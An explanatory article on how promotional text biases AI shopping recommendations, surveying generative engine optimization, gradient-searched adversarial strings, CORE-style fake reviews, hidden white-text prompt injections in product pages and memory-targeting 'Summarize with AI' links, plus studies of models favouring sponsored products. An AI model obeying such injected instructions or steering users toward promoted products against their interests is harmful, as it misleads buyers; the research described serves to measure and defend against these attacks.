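# How promotional text in training and retrieval data biases AI product recommendations

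## Promotional text and the two routes into a recommendation

When a user describes a need, AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini recommend a few products, usually with reasons and often with links. They draw on web pages and product listings that they retrieve when the user asks, and on associations that the underlying language model learned in training. Sellers write a good deal of the retrieved text and training data to promote their products.

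Shopping is a small share of what people do with these systems, but total use is so large that it still amounts to many conversations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement that put product and service recommendations at roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

### From a question to a ranked answer

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) includes the sample question "Find the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment." A search-augmented assistant is a language model that retrieves web pages or product listings and writes its answer from them. It handles such a question in stages.

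The model first turns the question into several searches. Google calls this query fan-out in a May 2026 guide for website owners. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn becomes separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. The vacuum question might become searches for decibel ratings, reviews of quiet models and vacuums that suit small flats.

Each search goes to an index, where a fast method selects candidate pages. Commercial assistants do not publish this step in detail, but Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built an open version of the whole process over 171,003 web documents. Their retriever uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight and correcting for length. It ranks pages separately by title, summary, headings, markup and body passage, then scores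 each page by adding up 1/(κ + rank) across these rankings, where κ is a constant. A page with a well-worded title can therefore be selected even if its body text is mediocre.

A reranker, a slower model that compares the query with each candidate passage, then reorders the candidates and decides which ones the assistant reads. In SAGEO Arena the cut falls after the tenth. What survives is the evidence bundle, the set of retrieved pages or listings that the model reads before it answers. The model then writes the recommendation and attaches citations. Kim and colleagues write the process as a nested function:

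answer = G(q, F(q, R(q, D)))

Here q is the query, D the index, R the retriever, F the reranker and G the model that generates the answer. Because of the nesting, a seller's page that R or F drops has no effect on G, however persuasive it is.

Deployed systems, too, can cite only a small share of the pages they retrieve. In September 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to ChatGPT and Gemini. When they used GPT-5.6-luna through OpenAI's developer interface, the search returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. Every cited page was among those the search had returned. The data do not show whether any of the retrieved pages, cited or not, influenced the answer.

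### From a web crawl to an answer from memory

The assistant can also recommend a quiet vacuum without searching. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page current in December 2026, lists this among the factors in product selection: "Model responses generated by ChatGPT before it considers any new search results." Such responses draw on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training on text months or years earlier.

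OpenAI trains its models on public internet text, data from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers supply. It then filters out websites known for spam and removes duplicate content. These steps would plausibly stop a notorious link farm, or one press release pasted onto 500 sites, but they do much less against a respectable company blog or 500 differently worded versions of the same praise.

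During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, across trillions of words by OpenAI's account, and the training program adjusts the model's weights after each batch of predictions. The weights come to store associations rather than a database of pages. If thousands of pages put a brand name close to the words "quiet vacuum", the model becomes more likely to name that brand when someone asks about quiet vacuums. The model can develop a learned brand preference for widely discussed brands this way, even if nobody runs a campaign. This preference is stored in the weights, so it appears even without retrieved text.

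Two further stages turn the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example conversations with good answers. In preference optimization, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, and training makes the one marked as better more probable relative to the other. Developers can also train a model specifically for shopping. OpenAI launched its shopping research feature in November 2025 on a version of GPT-5 mini that it had trained to read trusted sites and combine their information. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives scores for its outputs.

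The two routes differ in timing. A seller who edits a product page can affect answers as soon as the search index updates. Text meant for training must get past the filters and can't affect answers until the next model is released, but any effect it then has doesn't depend on a search and leaves no citation. The routes also interact, because the model that weighs the evidence bundle also has the associations learned in training. The same model writes the fan-out queries, so a brand it already associates with quiet vacuums can end up among the search terms.

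### What counts as promotional text

Promotional text is text that someone wrote or paid for to get a product chosen, whether or not its claims are true. Its honesty varies widely, as five texts about the same vacuum show.

| Text | What is false | What is undisclosed | What addresses the model instead of the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate specification sheet from the maker | Nothing | Nothing | At most some machine-readable fields |
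| The maker's listicle, "10 quietest vacuums", with its own model first | Perhaps no single sentence, though the ranking implies a comparison that may never have happened | The maker's stake, unless the article states it | Often the title and layout, which follow the wording of likely questions |
| A fake customer review | The purchase and the experience | Who wrote it and who paid | Nothing, necessarily |
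| An instruction hidden in a page, such as "always recommend X" | Nothing: a command is neither true nor false | The entire text | The entire text |
| A labelled advertisement | Nothing, necessarily | Nothing | Nothing |

A vacuum maker's specification sheet counts as promotional text because the maker publishes it to sell vacuums, but it may also contain the only decibel figure that answers the question. A filter that removed all promotional text would remove that figure too. Text written for machines is not suspect in itself either, since OpenAI invites merchants to send it product feeds.

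A listicle, an article that ranks or recommends several products in a category, can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate. If the list is on the website of a company that makes one of the products, a careful reader can see who published it. The publisher is harder to identify after an AI assistant combines the list with other pages into one paragraph of advice. In a related case, the US Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking that looks objective as deceptive if its publisher hides that payment decided the order.

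The fake review misleads because no customer wrote it, even if every remark about noise is correct. Reviews are user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages that any account holder can write without editorial approval. ChatGPT summarizes reviews from public websites, and OpenAI states that it does not verify them.

The hidden instruction is the only one of the five that a buyer cannot weigh, because the buyer never sees it. Such instructions already exist. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's report of hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links that steer assistants towards particular companies.

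### From search engine optimization to GEO

Sellers have long used search engine optimization (SEO), which adjusts keywords, links and page structure so that a page ranks higher in search results. An AI assistant makes much of the choice that search results leave to the user. This led to generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing or placing content so that AI assistants cite it or recommend what it promotes.

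The name "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which presented it as help for website owners and small businesses. For each query, the researchers fetched the top five Google results, had a language model rewrite one of them, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write an answer from all five. They scored the rewritten page by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited it, giving later sentences less weight. An unmodified page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of about 40%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Keyword stuffing, the old SEO trick of repeating the query's words, lowered it to 17.7.

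Those numbers started a field of research, but they have limited bearing on shopping with a current assistant. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, and only about a tenth of the benchmark's queries were transactional. The rewritten page was always among the five sources, so the experiment tested generation but not retrieval. Because the measure divides one answer among its sources, a page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the top page lost 30%.

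GEO has since moved beyond the seller's own site. According to Wen and colleagues, GEO firms generate posts to match many likely questions and spread them across outside platforms such as Reddit. Google says that its AI features rest on its ordinary search ranking, that good SEO therefore still applies, and that seeking inauthentic mentions across the web helps less than sellers may think. Google has an interest in discouraging the practice, so that last claim needs independent testing.

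Wen and colleagues argue that benign and malicious GEO practitioners both seek visibility, but differ in whether they keep to the truth. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, stress that a rewritten page can work without containing a false statement or an instruction. In practice, though, rewriting often introduces invented claims. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, applied the add-statistics recipe to 80 product descriptions, and an automated checker flagged all 80 for numbers that contradicted the product's specifications or had no support in them.

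### Advertising that the operator sells

These outside promoters have to get their text in front of the model, but the company that runs the assistant can promote products directly through the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user's question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a system prompt that encouraged but did not order them to favour flights from sponsoring airlines. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price in more than half the trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models and found an average rate of 47%.

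Those were simulations of what an operator could do. The advertising now on sale seems milder. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show sponsored units below its responses to users on the Free and Go plans, while Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of advertisements. The operator's conflict of interest is real, but it calls for different remedies than slanted text from outsiders. An operator can stop slanting its own instructions, but it has to find outsiders' slanted text among pages it did not write.

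### What studies measure

Experiments on promotional text measure four main outcomes. Inclusion is the share of answers that name the product. Rank is the product's position in the list, and mean rank averages it over many questions. Top-1 rate is the share of answers that put the product first; with six equally attractive candidates, chance alone would give 16.7%. Citation is the share of answers that link to a given page. It doesn't measure whether the product is recommended, since an answer can cite the maker's specification sheet for the product's noise level and then recommend a rival.

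Kong and colleagues found that a higher top-1 rate can accompany a worse mean rank. In November 2026 they published live web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, with identical specifications and nearly identical prices but different descriptions and reviews. They gave an assistant all six links and asked for a ranking. Versions rewritten with a method called CORE, which the team had tuned partly on ChatGPT's rankings, came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT with GPT-6. They came first slightly more often on Grok than on Gemini 3.6 Thinking (67.5% against 66.3%), but their mean rank was worse on Grok (2.21 against 2.01) because they ranked lower on average when they didn't come first. Any two of the three assistants picked the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands. Because the assistants received the links directly, the experiment did not test whether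 CORE would have helped a page get found.

Gains in retrieval can also disappear at later stages. In SAGEO Arena, with GPT-5-mini writing the answers, Kim and colleagues tested ten methods of rewriting titles, summaries and other structural fields. On average, the share of target pages in the retriever's top 20 rose from 58% to 71%, but the share in the reranker's top ten fell from 100% to 83%. The second share could not have risen, because the team had picked only pages that were already in the top ten. The citation rate rose only slightly, from 50% to 52%. Shopping was the only one of the nine domains where every method made citation less likely, perhaps because product pages are already polished and the rewrites moved them away from the casual tone of the questions.

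Recommendations also vary between runs. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. Inconsistent product names make that figure somewhat too low. Even so, researchers who ask only once before a rewrite and once after it will see products enter and leave the answer for reasons unrelated to the rewrite.

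## Optimized strings and hidden instructions in product pages

A vacuum maker that wants a recommendation can publish a low decibel figure. This is persuasion because it offers a reason that a buyer could also weigh, even if the figure is false. Optimized strings and hidden instructions influence the model without giving the buyer a reason to choose the product.

An optimized string is a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes) that a program has chosen to make a desired answer more likely. It often looks like gibberish. An injected instruction is an ordinary sentence that tells the model what to recommend. It can work because the model receives the user's question and the retrieved pages as one continuous text and can't reliably distinguish instructions from information. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker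 puts the instruction in something the model will read instead of typing it into the chat. Sellers can hide either kind of text from shoppers, for instance by making it white on a white background.

Three papers from 2024 showed that optimized strings and hidden instructions in product pages can change AI product recommendations. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the reported success rates are out of date, but later attacks build on the same mechanisms.

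### Searching for a string

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) invented a catalogue of ten coffee machines, each with a description, price, rating and capacity. They gave the catalogue to Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and asked for an affordable machine. They first tried to promote the ColdBrew Master, which the model almost never recommended because it cost $199. They added a string to one field of its listing and changed nothing else.

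To find the string, they fixed the opening of the answer they wanted and searched for the string *s* that made this opening most probable. That means minimizing the loss

L(s) = −log p("1. ColdBrew Master" | system prompt, catalogue containing s, question)

The loss would be zero if the model were certain to begin its answer that way. Controlling the opening is enough because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Once the model has listed the target product first, the rest of its answer tends to be consistent with that ranking. In Kumar and Lakkaraju's example, Llama-2 went on to describe the $199 machine as "relatively inexpensive".

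Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to try. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers published in 2023 for getting past models' safety training. The string starts as a row of asterisks. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if a different token stood at a given position. It then picks a position at random and swaps in one of the most promising tokens. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so a seller can't run this search directly on a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT.

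The ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first in about 100 iterations. A second target, the $89 QuickBrew Express, usually came second without an optimized string and needed about 1,000 iterations to reach first place.

Those results came from tests with the catalogue in one fixed order, which no seller can count on in a real search. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products in 200 test runs, the string improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of them and made no difference in nearly all the others. For the QuickBrew Express, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. A string optimized on a single prompt is fitted to that prompt, including the listings that come before and after the string. So they also shuffled the catalogue at every iteration of the optimization, which favours tokens that help under many different orders. The resulting strings improved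 the rank far more often and rarely lowered it.

The 2024 method did less well in a retest on newer models. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) ran it on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, again placing the target at random. In lists of ten products, the target's average rank ranged from 3.5 (on Llama-3.1-8B) to 5.8 (on Vicuna-7B), while chance alone would give 5.5. The targets may have ranked lower than that before the strings were added, and Tang and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, so they had little reason to tune it hard. A simple filter would also catch the strings, because their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, ran from about 2,400 to 143,000.

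StealthRank, the replacement that Tang and colleagues propose, keeps the old loss and adds two penalties:

E = λ₁E_rank + λ₂E_fluency + λ₃E_words

The second term penalizes unnatural wording, and the third penalizes words from a blacklist, such as "recommend" and "top choice". The λs set the weight of each term. The program adjusts scores for all possible tokens in small steps, adding some random noise, and converts the scores into words at the end. On the same lists of ten, the targets reached average ranks between 1.46 and 2.50, with perplexities of 51 to 110.

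When Tang and colleagues removed the penalties and optimized for rank alone on Llama-3.1-8B, 62% of the texts contained blacklisted words, compared with 6% when they used all three terms. Without the penalties, the search thus drifted towards open requests for a high rank. The starting point may have encouraged this, since the search began from a text that the model wrote when asked for a prompt to put the product at the top.

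### Instructions, and what they override

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured what determines a model's product rankings before trying to manipulate them. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to describe each rival's product, so that a Samsung tablet could appear with the text from the page of CHUWI, a lesser-known brand. They then mixed names, page texts and positions in the prompt and computed an F-statistic for each factor, which divides the variation in rank between groups by the variation within them. A value of 1 means the factor has no effect.

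GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B relied heavily on the brand and model name. GPT-4 Turbo made little use of the page text, and ranked the Samsung tablet highly when it was paired with any page text except CHUWI's. All the models favoured products whose pages came early in the prompt. For Mixtral 8x22, this position had more influence than any other factor, with a median F-statistic of about 127. The relative influence of these factors also varied by product category, so a seller's wording may matter a good deal for some kinds of product and hardly at all for others.

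The team then tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category. A second language model wrote text to place at the start of the product's page, then revised it based on how the recommending model ranked the product. The program kept the best attempts and generated new variations from them. This search needs only the recommending model's answers, not its weights. With GPT-4 Turbo, the CHUWI tablet went from the lower half of the list to consistently ranking first.

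The table shows the average effect across all categories. A product ranked first of eight scores 8 points, and one ranked last scores 1. The right-hand column shows the gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain.

| Model | Mean gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
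| Sonar Large Online, with texts written for GPT-4 Turbo | 2.89 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo barely used the page text as evidence about the product, yet text injected in the same place closed most of the product's gap to first place. Giving little weight to a seller's claims evidently did not protect the model from injected instructions.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested Sonar Large Online, a commercial model with web access from the search company Perplexity. They hosted altered copies of the pages, repeated the injected text 15 times in each, and gave Sonar the links. The texts had about half as strong an effect on Sonar, which nobody had tuned them for. However, supplying the links skipped the search stage, and the team had only anecdotal results for Perplexity's full product.

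### Invented cameras on live assistants

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, used more realistic conditions. They put 50 pages for invented products on a website they controlled and queried Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two search-augmented assistants already in public use. Some pages included text in tiny white type that told the assistant to recommend only that page's product and not to mention the instruction.

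When Bing Copilot chose between invented cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time if there was no injection. An injection of one hidden sentence raised the rate to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras, which was enough to offset the invented brand's lack of reputation.

The most effective texts were explicit orders, but orders were hard to separate from persuasion. In some cases, greeting Bing by name and praising the product was enough. Praise also worked better when it echoed the user's request. A camera was the only one mentioned in 36% of answers when its injected text matched the wording of the question, compared with 0% to 9% when it didn't. Ordinary SEO also advises sellers to match the words buyers use, so a rule against this technique would be hard to write.

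The instruction can be on a different page from the seller's. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on one page to cite only a particular invented newspaper, whose own page contained no such instruction. Bing followed the instruction in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% when a page promoted itself. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page with the instruction, which would let the beneficiary deny involvement. The method worked best when that page came last in the search results, whereas an SEO firm would normally want a page near the top.

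The main weakness of these experiments is that the team had to tell the assistants, in its questions, to search its own site, because the new pages would never have ranked in an open search. As a partial check, the team added an instruction to its laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well for the laboratory's name. When asked general questions about the laboratory, both assistants then favoured that page and often left out the laboratory's main website, even though the main website was the top search result. The team reported the flaws to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged them and began building further protections.

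### When every seller does it

If an injection helps one seller, its rivals have a reason to inject too. Nestaas and colleagues gave the assistants four competing listings and varied how many contained an injection. Each seller without an injection gained by adding one, no matter how many rivals had done so. But when all four had one, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off.

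Every seller can lose, because an assistant can recommend several products in one answer, or none. In a two-camera test, Bing recommended both cameras every time until one camera's page included an injection. Claude 3 Opus, which the team accessed through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when there were several injections.

Sellers meet in the same market again and again, which could in principle restrain them. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma repeated without end. In the textbook version of that game, sellers can sustain restraint if

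δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where δ is the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit, T the payoff from attacking alone, R the payoff when nobody attacks, and P the payoff when everybody does. One conclusion of the paper is that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive. The textbook formula suggests a reason: if attacks are cheap, a lower success rate shrinks both the gain from attacking and the harm from retaliation, so the ratio hardly moves.

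Companies that provide software tools for AI agents compete in the same way to have their tools chosen, and some charge for each call. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, and choose among them by reading their names and descriptions. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed one manipulated tool among five equivalent ones, for eight kinds of task and five models. Adding a sentence that called the tool the world's best made the models choose it 100% of the time in most settings. With subtler advertising language, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the tool 92% of the time on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63% and GPT-4o 22%.

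Wang and colleagues compared these rates with the chance rate of 16.7% but did not measure what the models chose without manipulation. GPT-4o often picked a tool either every time or never. For example, it always picked the manipulated clock tool under one advertising style and never under the other three, so something besides the wording may have affected its choices.

In another test, six of eight clock tools had manipulative names or descriptions. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose a plainly described tool every time, explaining that it was the most straightforward. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose a manipulated one. At least for this one task, honest sellers had an advantage with the first three models once most of their competitors used manipulative text.

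### Evidence from 2026

An injected instruction can only work if the assistant retrieves the page. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how well retrieval keeps out older kinds of search spam, such as keyword stuffing, link farms and pages that show search engines different content from what visitors see. They collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 results and ran the matching queries three times each on nine search-augmented systems. The systems kept 99.78% of the spam out of their final references, mostly at the retrieval stage, which stopped 98.2% of the cases that reached it.

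That figure probably overstates how well the systems resist spam. The team had picked pages that ranked high on Google for an exact phrase, and many would presumably have dropped out of another engine's results, or out of Google's after a small change of wording. Most of the systems reword the query before they search. When the researchers ran the reworded queries on Google, 98% no longer brought up the spam page.

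Li and colleagues base their defence against malicious GEO partly on the work of Chen and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that retrieval removes classical spam while manipulation aimed at the generator still succeeds. The claim about the generator goes beyond what Chen and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues created 450 blog sites for invented brands, 50 for each of nine treatments, and asked for recommendations from their own domain only, so the sites did not compete with the open web. The best treatments were shorter paragraphs and text stuffed with likely rewordings of the query. Short paragraphs accounted for 37.5% of the final citations on Perplexity and 59% on GPT Researcher, an open-source system, compared with the 11% expected if all nine treatments had worked equally well.

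Any honest seller can shorten paragraphs, so this is hardly an attack in the sense of the 2024 papers. The Perplexity result may also rest on as few as eight citations, since its percentages are all multiples of 12.5. Chen and colleagues left injected instructions out of the experiment. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, the models they used for ChatGPT and Gemini, refused to open the test pages.

Sellers are trying injections. In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The company searched for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini judge whether each was out of place, and checked the results by hand. It found business websites with instructions telling AI assistants to promote them over others, including an elaborate one that an automated SEO tool had apparently written. Most of the injections it found were crude. Detections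 in a separate malicious category, which covers data theft and sabotage, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not test whether any assistant obeyed the injections.

Google regards the underlying weakness as a problem that needs continuing work rather than a one-time fix (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Companies use these prompts to try to add instructions to the assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The instructions are to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores them, its later recommendations can favor the company even when the evidence bundle contains no page from that company.

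## Fluent persuasion in product descriptions and reviews

Persuasive text is fluent prose that gives the model a reason to choose a product. A vacuum maker might cite acoustic engineers (authority), mention 10,000 buyers last month (social proof), warn that only three are left (scarcity), or claim that rival vacuums start to rattle after a year (comparison). It might also tell a story about a customer who considers each alternative and chooses the maker's vacuum.

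Added information can change a product's rank just as persuasive wording can. If a maker adds a missing noise level to a vacuum's listing, a model asked for a quiet vacuum should rank it differently, so a change in rank doesn't by itself show that the model is biased. The change is justified if the added text is true and relevant to the buyer's request. A claim that a face cream was tested in a clinical trial is informative only if the trial took place, and a model that reads only the listing can't check this. The more useful experiments therefore hold the product's specifications fixed and change only the wording, or attach an invented claim to a product that lacks something the buyer asked for.

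### Text tuned against the ranker

Some of the highest success rates come from CORE, a method that Jin, Chen and colleagues published in February 2026 in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*. They took 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories, collected the top ten search results for each product, and gave the ten listings to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 or Grok 3 to rank. They always tried to promote the last of the ten.

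CORE adds text to that product's listing and needs only the model's rankings, not its weights:

1. A language model reads the query, the ten listings and the desired ranking, and drafts a rationale that a shopper might give for that ranking.
2. The program appends the draft to the target's listing and has the ranking model rank all ten products.
3. It scores how similar the result is to the desired ranking. If the score is below 0.7, a language model revises the draft and the program tries again, until the draft passes or the attempts run out.

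By default the same model played every part, so GPT-4o wrote and revised the text that GPT-4o then ranked.

The drafts came in two styles. Reasoning-style text works through the comparison as a shopper might. Review-style text makes a similar argument in the past tense, with phrases such as "After buying this item, I compared it to alternatives and found". These reviews are fake, since nobody had bought anything. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to the reasoning style, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 responded more to the reviews. Jin and colleagues also tried optimized strings, which had perplexities of 1,000 to 2,000, against about 30 for ordinary listings. The reviews were also close to 30, so a filter that catches gibberish would let them through.

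With the best style, the target ranked first in 80.3% of trials, in the top three in 86.6% and in the top five in 91.4%. Without the added text, all three rates were 0%, because the models largely kept the listings in the order they received them. That baseline is unusually low. If the models had still kept the input order, shuffling the ten listings would have put the target first about 10% of the time and in the top five about half the time.

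The effect is too large for the baseline to explain, and it appeared again in a fairer test on a newer model. In the November 2026 experiment by Kong and colleagues, ChatGPT with GPT-6 put the CORE version of a product first far more often than expected by chance.

### Which cues work on which models

A search like CORE's finds effective text but doesn't show which part makes it effective. Chu and Hou (2026) tested one cue at a time in *Incumbent Advantage*. In their second experiment, a model chose between two skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and one from an invented brand. When both descriptions were neutral, the model chose the invented brand only about 4% of the time.

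Chu and Hou then added a few sentences to the invented brand's description. The authority text credited board-certified dermatologists and cited a fictitious peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. The social proof text mentioned thousands of positive reviews, and the anchoring text compared the product to others at two to three times the price. The scarcity text said that batches of 500 sold out within days, and the loss aversion text warned that skin damage would build up without the product. The table gives the share of choices that went to the invented brand.

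| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Social proof | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Anchoring | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 25% | 2% |

Claude and Gemini ignored sales pressure almost completely, but were open to claims that looked like evidence.

Stronger wording could backfire. As the authority text went from subtle to moderate to aggressive, the invented brand's win rate on GPT-4o mini rose from 15.0% to 68.8% to 92.5%. On Claude, it rose from 13.8% to 55.0% and then fell to 8.8%. Combining authority with social proof raised the rate to 91.2% on GPT-4o mini but lowered it to 21.2% on Claude.

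Chu and Hou suggest that Claude treats the combination as too good to be true. They may be right, but they used only one wording per level, and the aggressive version changes the content as well as the tone. It replaces the trial's sample size and p-value with a Stanford partnership, an award and a 97% endorsement rate. The loss of those statistics may explain Claude's response to the aggressive version, but it is a less likely explanation for the combined text, which presumably still included the trial.

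To express a cue's effect in terms of product quality, Chu and Hou used results from their first experiment, in which the invented brand had a real advantage. Let f(x) be its win rate when its rating is x stars higher than the real brand's. A cue with win rate w is then worth

x = f⁻¹(w)

stars. Averaged over the three models, authority won 73.3% of choices, which corresponds to 0.17 stars. On the equivalent curves for price and reviews, it corresponds to a 15.3% discount or 1.92 times as many reviews. Social proof was worth 0.08 stars and the other three cues about 0.01 or less.

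The 0.17-star estimate is imprecise because the curve flattens after reaching 64.3% at a tenth of a star, peaking at 76.7%, while the 95% confidence interval for authority runs from 58.9% to 86.7%. At the bottom of that interval, the cue is worth about 0.09 stars, and at the top it is worth more than any rating advantage in the experiment. The average also obscures a difference in Claude's choices. A better rating won at most about 42.5% of them, however large the advantage, while a made-up trial won the invented brand 55%.

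### When the promoted product is worse

In the skincare test, the two products were equally good on paper, so the model had little else to go on. Tang, Zhang and colleagues set a harder test in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (March 2026). For each of 200 shopping queries, one product met every requirement and the others each missed exactly one, such as the preferred brand. The team added a cue to one of the weaker products and measured accuracy, the share of queries for which the model still picked the product that met every requirement.

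| Model | Claimed sales, before → after | False link to a famous brand, before → after | Flash-sale message, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 → 62.5 | 86.5 → 76.5 | 86.5 → 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 → 55.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 72.0 → 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 → 66.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 → 71.0 | 89.5 → 84.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 |

The most damaging of these was a bandwagon cue, a claim that thousands of people had recently bought the product. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 84.0% to 55.5%, a fall of 28.5 points (the paper prints 24.5, which doesn't match its own figures). The size of that fall is also uncertain because the model's accuracy before any cue ranged from 72.0% to 94.0% across the benchmark's shopping tests, even though the task should be much the same in each. But all four models lost at least 18.5 points to the bandwagon cue, so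 there is little doubt that it lowers accuracy.

Only GPT-4o responded much to the flash-sale message. Similarly, GPT-4o mini was the only model Chu and Hou tested that responded much to scarcity. Susceptibility to urgency may therefore be specific to that generation of OpenAI models.

The benchmark also included an explicit command to buy the weaker product. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 40.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 92.5% to 97.0%. The newer model had apparently learned to resist commands, but a sales figure still misled it. Defences against the injected instructions of 2024 may therefore not work against persuasion.

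It is debatable how bad these choices are for the buyer. Someone might sensibly give up a preferred brand for a product that 10,000 people bought last month, if the claim is true. A cue may also matter only when the options are closely matched. In the benchmark's hiring test, GPT-4o chose among job applicants. An authority cue lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% when the best applicant met one more of three criteria than the others, but accuracy stayed at about 99% when the margin was two criteria. Tang, Zhang and colleagues report this comparison only for hiring, but the same pattern would make sense for shopping, where a buyer comparing similar products usually faces a close choice.

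### Labelled advertisements

A medical experiment from November 2026 suggests that models give too much weight to promotional text even when it is labelled, so failure to recognise it is not the only cause. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 33 clinical cases written by physicians. They presented each case either alone or right after a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as one. The team analysed 258,559 responses. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the rate rose from 0% to 100%.

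The label evidently did not cancel the effect, though it may have reduced it. Testing for a reduction would require comparing labelled and unlabelled versions of the same advertisement, but the reported results compare a labelled advertisement with no advertisement. Because the advertisements were real, some of the models may also have been responding to accurate information about the drugs.

Again, the advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among reasonable options, and often all the treatments were clinically appropriate. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. That is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence hard for a patient or physician to notice. In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, though more of them repeated its claims.

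### Rewrites that do little

In other experiments, rewriting a description barely affected recommendations. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods such as using a more authoritative tone, adding statistics and simplifying the language. Several of the methods came from the original GEO paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. In the shopping tests, a model received about ten descriptions of retail products, video games or books and recommended its top five. The benchmark also covered three kinds of question answering.

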